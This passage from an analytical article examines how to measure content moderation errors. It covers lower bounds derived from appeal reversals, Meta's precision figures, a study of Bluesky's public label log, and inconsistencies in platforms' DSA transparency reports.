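The US Department of Labor has run this kind of check on denied claims for unemployment benefits since 2001. A platform could easily afford one too. At the $15 per review assumed earlier, having two people read 3,000 denials would cost $90,000. But measuring mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* cites a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5–10% of its draft decisions for a quality review. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back to the board.

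### Limits that a platform's own records set

Some mistakes are already on record because the platform admitted them by reversing its decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a November 2026 paper by three authors at Meta, works out what those reversals can prove. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its method on any platform's records.

Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself judged wrong, so the number of wrongful removals is at least the number of successful appeals. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be mistakes, removes a million items, and then reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform has broken its promise. An auditor doesn't need to know how many wronged posters never appealed, because counting them could only raise the figure. This minimum is therefore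 more useful here than an overturn rate, which depends heavily on who chooses to appeal.

The platform could reply that it granted some of those appeals out of goodwill or by mistake. To bring the figure back down to 3%, it would have to show that more than 36% of the reversals (17,000 of 47,000) were undeserved. The check also works before all the appeals are in, because the platform exceeds the limit as soon as reversals pass 30,000.

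User reports set a similar limit on recall. Suppose a platform left up 140,000 items until users reported them, then removed them. It also made 1,000,000 other removals. Even if all of those were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%. Unreported violations could only lower that figure, so a company that had promised 95% recall would have failed.

The same arithmetic applies to report triage. If a platform upholds 100,000 reports and later grants appeals from 8,000 reporters whose reports it had denied, its miss rate is at least 8,000/108,000, or 7.4%.

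These conclusions depend on several conditions:

- Every reversal must belong to the same group of decisions as the total, and count only once. Reversals recorded in June may concern removals made in March, so dividing June's reversals by June's removals can give a false result.
- The second review must apply the same policy and the same standard to the same evidence.
- The platform must have set its target in advance, and without using appeal results to define it.
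- For the limit on recall, the removals must include everything that any of the platform's systems removed under that rule. If another system had correctly removed two million more items in the example, the limit would rise from 87.7% to 95.5%, and the platform might have kept its promise.

The first condition can easily fail because a table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts restored when engineers withdrew a faulty classifier. The paper recommends checking for this kind of mismatch before concluding that moderation is bad.

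The condition about evidence matters most for NCII. If Ruth's former boyfriend wins his appeal with a message the first reviewer never saw, the reversal doesn't count, because the original decision may have been right on the evidence available. If Ruth wins her appeal by adding that she is the woman in the picture, that reversal doesn't count either. These limits therefore leave out every mistake that only new evidence can reveal.

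Passing the check doesn't prove that a platform makes few mistakes. Its appeal form may be hard to find, or it may have rejected appeals that it should have granted, which lowers the count. Sometimes a platform can't fail. If posters can appeal only 20,000 of a million removals, reversing all 20,000 would show an error rate of just 2%, so the platform can't exceed a 3% limit. Under the paper's proposal, platforms would report such cases as uninformative, and would decide what counts as uninformative before they look at the data.

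The paper proves that comparing reversals with the platform's own audit doesn't strengthen the check. Suppose an audit estimates that between 30,000 and 50,000 of a million removals were wrong, and an alarm goes off if reversals exceed 50,000. If moderation gets much worse, a sound audit's upper estimate might rise to 110,000, and the alarm threshold would rise with it. Reversals can't exceed the true number of mistakes, so the alarm tests the audit rather than the moderation, and can go off only if the audit's interval is wrong or one of the conditions fails.

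### Reading Meta's accuracy figures

Meta's headline figure on wrongful removals is easy to misread. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. That percentage is of everything users posted, hundreds of billions of items, more than 99% of which stayed up. Of the items Meta removed, about one in ten was a mistake. If users posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months.

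The error rate has changed little since then. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes it as steady in late 2025, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals. At the end of June 2026, Meta put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

None of these figures covers denied reports. Meta estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025), and a denied report leads to no action. If a platform upholds 91 valid reports and 9 invalid ones, its precision is 91% whether it has denied ten or ten thousand other valid reports.

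Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a second measure, an estimate of how many items the company wrongly removed. That number can fall because a company removes less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter in early 2025, after Meta limited proactive enforcement to its most serious rules. If precision stayed constant, that drop would halve wrongful spam removals but leave more spam up.

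The measurements also depend on who labels the samples. When the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed such increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026 Meta said it was starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If similar models make the decisions and grade them, both may miss the same veiled threats, and the published figures would look better than they should. An outside group could check this by having people label part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

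In Meta's tests, its newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. These results are also hard to interpret without knowing how well people did. If one in ten removals was wrong before, 13% fewer mistakes on the same number of removals would leave 8.7% wrong. How much less harmful content gets through depends on how many violations people were already finding. If they found 50 of every 100, the AI would find 55 and miss 10% fewer. If they found 80, it would find 88 and miss 40% fewer. Neither result shows how the AI handles a report like Ruth's.

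### What an open log reveals about Bluesky

Outside researchers can check a platform's decisions if it publishes them one by one. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, lets anyone download a log of the labels its default moderation service attaches to posts, such as "porn", "threat" or "rude". The app hides each labelled post, shows a warning or displays the label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million labels from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*.

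Researchers drew two samples of 1,000 Bluesky posts each. The first contained posts that Bluesky had labelled, divided almost evenly among nine types of harm, and the second was chosen at random from the whole network. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in the first sample. In the random sample they found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%.

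| Label | Posts in 2025 | Median time from posting to label | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 51% |

The 83.7% understates precision across the network, because the sample gave rare labels as much weight as common ones. Weighting each label by how often it is used raises the figure to about 95%, mainly because there are so many correct "porn" labels. That average doesn't show how often Bluesky is wrong when it hides a post as rude. Some of the disagreement over rudeness and intolerance may be the researchers' error, though. They judged replies without seeing the posts they answered, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen.

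The recall figure rests on only 27 posts, and the true value could be anywhere between about 11% and 41%. Recall also differs greatly between software and people. The software had caught six of the ten harmful posts of the kinds it handles, mostly sexual or graphic pictures. Moderators handle most rude, intolerant and threatening posts, and they had labelled none of the other 17. They mainly see posts that someone has reported or that the system has flagged. The log doesn't show whether anyone reported those 17 posts, so moderators may have rejected reports about them, or nobody may have reported them.

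To find out why the software misses pictures, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled pictures and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran the unlabelled posts through an image classifier that Bluesky uses, then applied Bluesky's published rules for turning the classifier's scores into labels. The rules flagged 47 of the posts. The researchers found that 36 of the other 289 were harmful. In 22 of these, the classifier had detected something, but the score fell below the fixed threshold. In the other 14, it gave a high score to a feature that no rule covered.

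Bluesky's published rules apply a "self-harm" label only when the classifier's score is at least 0.96. If the scores were calibrated, that threshold would make sense only if missing a self-harm post were 1/24 as bad as wrongly applying the label. This is hard to defend when the usual penalty is a warning that readers can click through. Recalibrating the scores may be a better answer, since nobody outside Bluesky knows whether a score of 0.96 means a 96% chance that the label is correct. The rules date from 2024 and may have changed, though they reproduced 93% of Bluesky's labels in the test.

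### The quality of DSA reporting

The DSA should make this kind of comparison possible for much larger platforms. They must submit a statement of reasons for every restriction to a public database and publish regular reports with totals. Since July 2025, they have had to use a common template for these reports and give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, along with the method behind each figure.

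Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the new template, which cover the second half of 2025, for eight social media platforms. The first three columns below give the platforms' own figures. If each platform calculated all three on the same set of items, they also determine what share of those items broke the rules:

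share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The last column applies this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |
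| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook can miss nearly half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. If a million posts included 1,000 violations, software that found 520 of them and wrongly flagged 22 harmless posts would be right 99.95% of the time.

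TikTok's three figures, including its recall of 94%, are consistent only if nearly everything in its test broke the rules. It may have tested the software on content that had already been flagged, which would leave out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures fit a normal mix of posts, so its recall of 52% could be the more realistic estimate. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, perhaps because it averaged them across countries or defined accuracy differently. YouTube's recall would mean that its software finds fewer than two in 1,000 violations, which is hard to reconcile with the 30 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative against user content. YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements.

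The counts of actions that followed reports are no more reliable. The database and the platforms' own reports should give the same number of actions based on notices of illegal content, but their figures often differ greatly.

| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
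| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |

For Snapchat, one figure is nearly 600 times the other. X sent about 218,000 statements of reasons to the database. It described almost all of them as decisions about synthetic media that people made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated.

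Better data entry could fix much of this, but the database would still contain nothing about false denials. A platform submits a statement only when it restricts something, so a notice it wrongly rejects leaves no entry. The reports do give the number of notices each platform received, so a reader can estimate how many led to action, but not how many should have.

The DSA also doesn't require platforms to commit to a level of accuracy in advance. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that the 47,000 reversals in its example would prove nothing about a company that had never set a limit. The law doesn't define accuracy either, so a company can count every decision that wasn't successfully appealed as correct, and could then raise its published accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

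### What platforms should publish

In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn asks companies to publish figures on Take It Down requests by the end of 2026, including how many they received and rejected, how long removals took, and how many images they later restored. Those numbers would show how often a platform denies requests, but not how often it is wrong to do so. A fuller account would give these figures for each type of report and each major language:

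- the number of reports that the platform upheld, denied and closed without review;
- the share of a random sample of denied and expired reports that proved valid, with its 95% interval and a description of how the platform rechecked them;
- the share of a random sample of upheld reports that proved invalid, separately for removals and account bans;
- the miss rate and false-alarm rate calculated from those samples;
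- the median time from report to decision, and the time within which the platform decided 90% of reports;
- the number of appeals from reporters and from posters, grouped by the date of the original decision, with the number that succeeded and how many of those involved new evidence;
- the limits on each kind of mistake that the platform had set before the period began.
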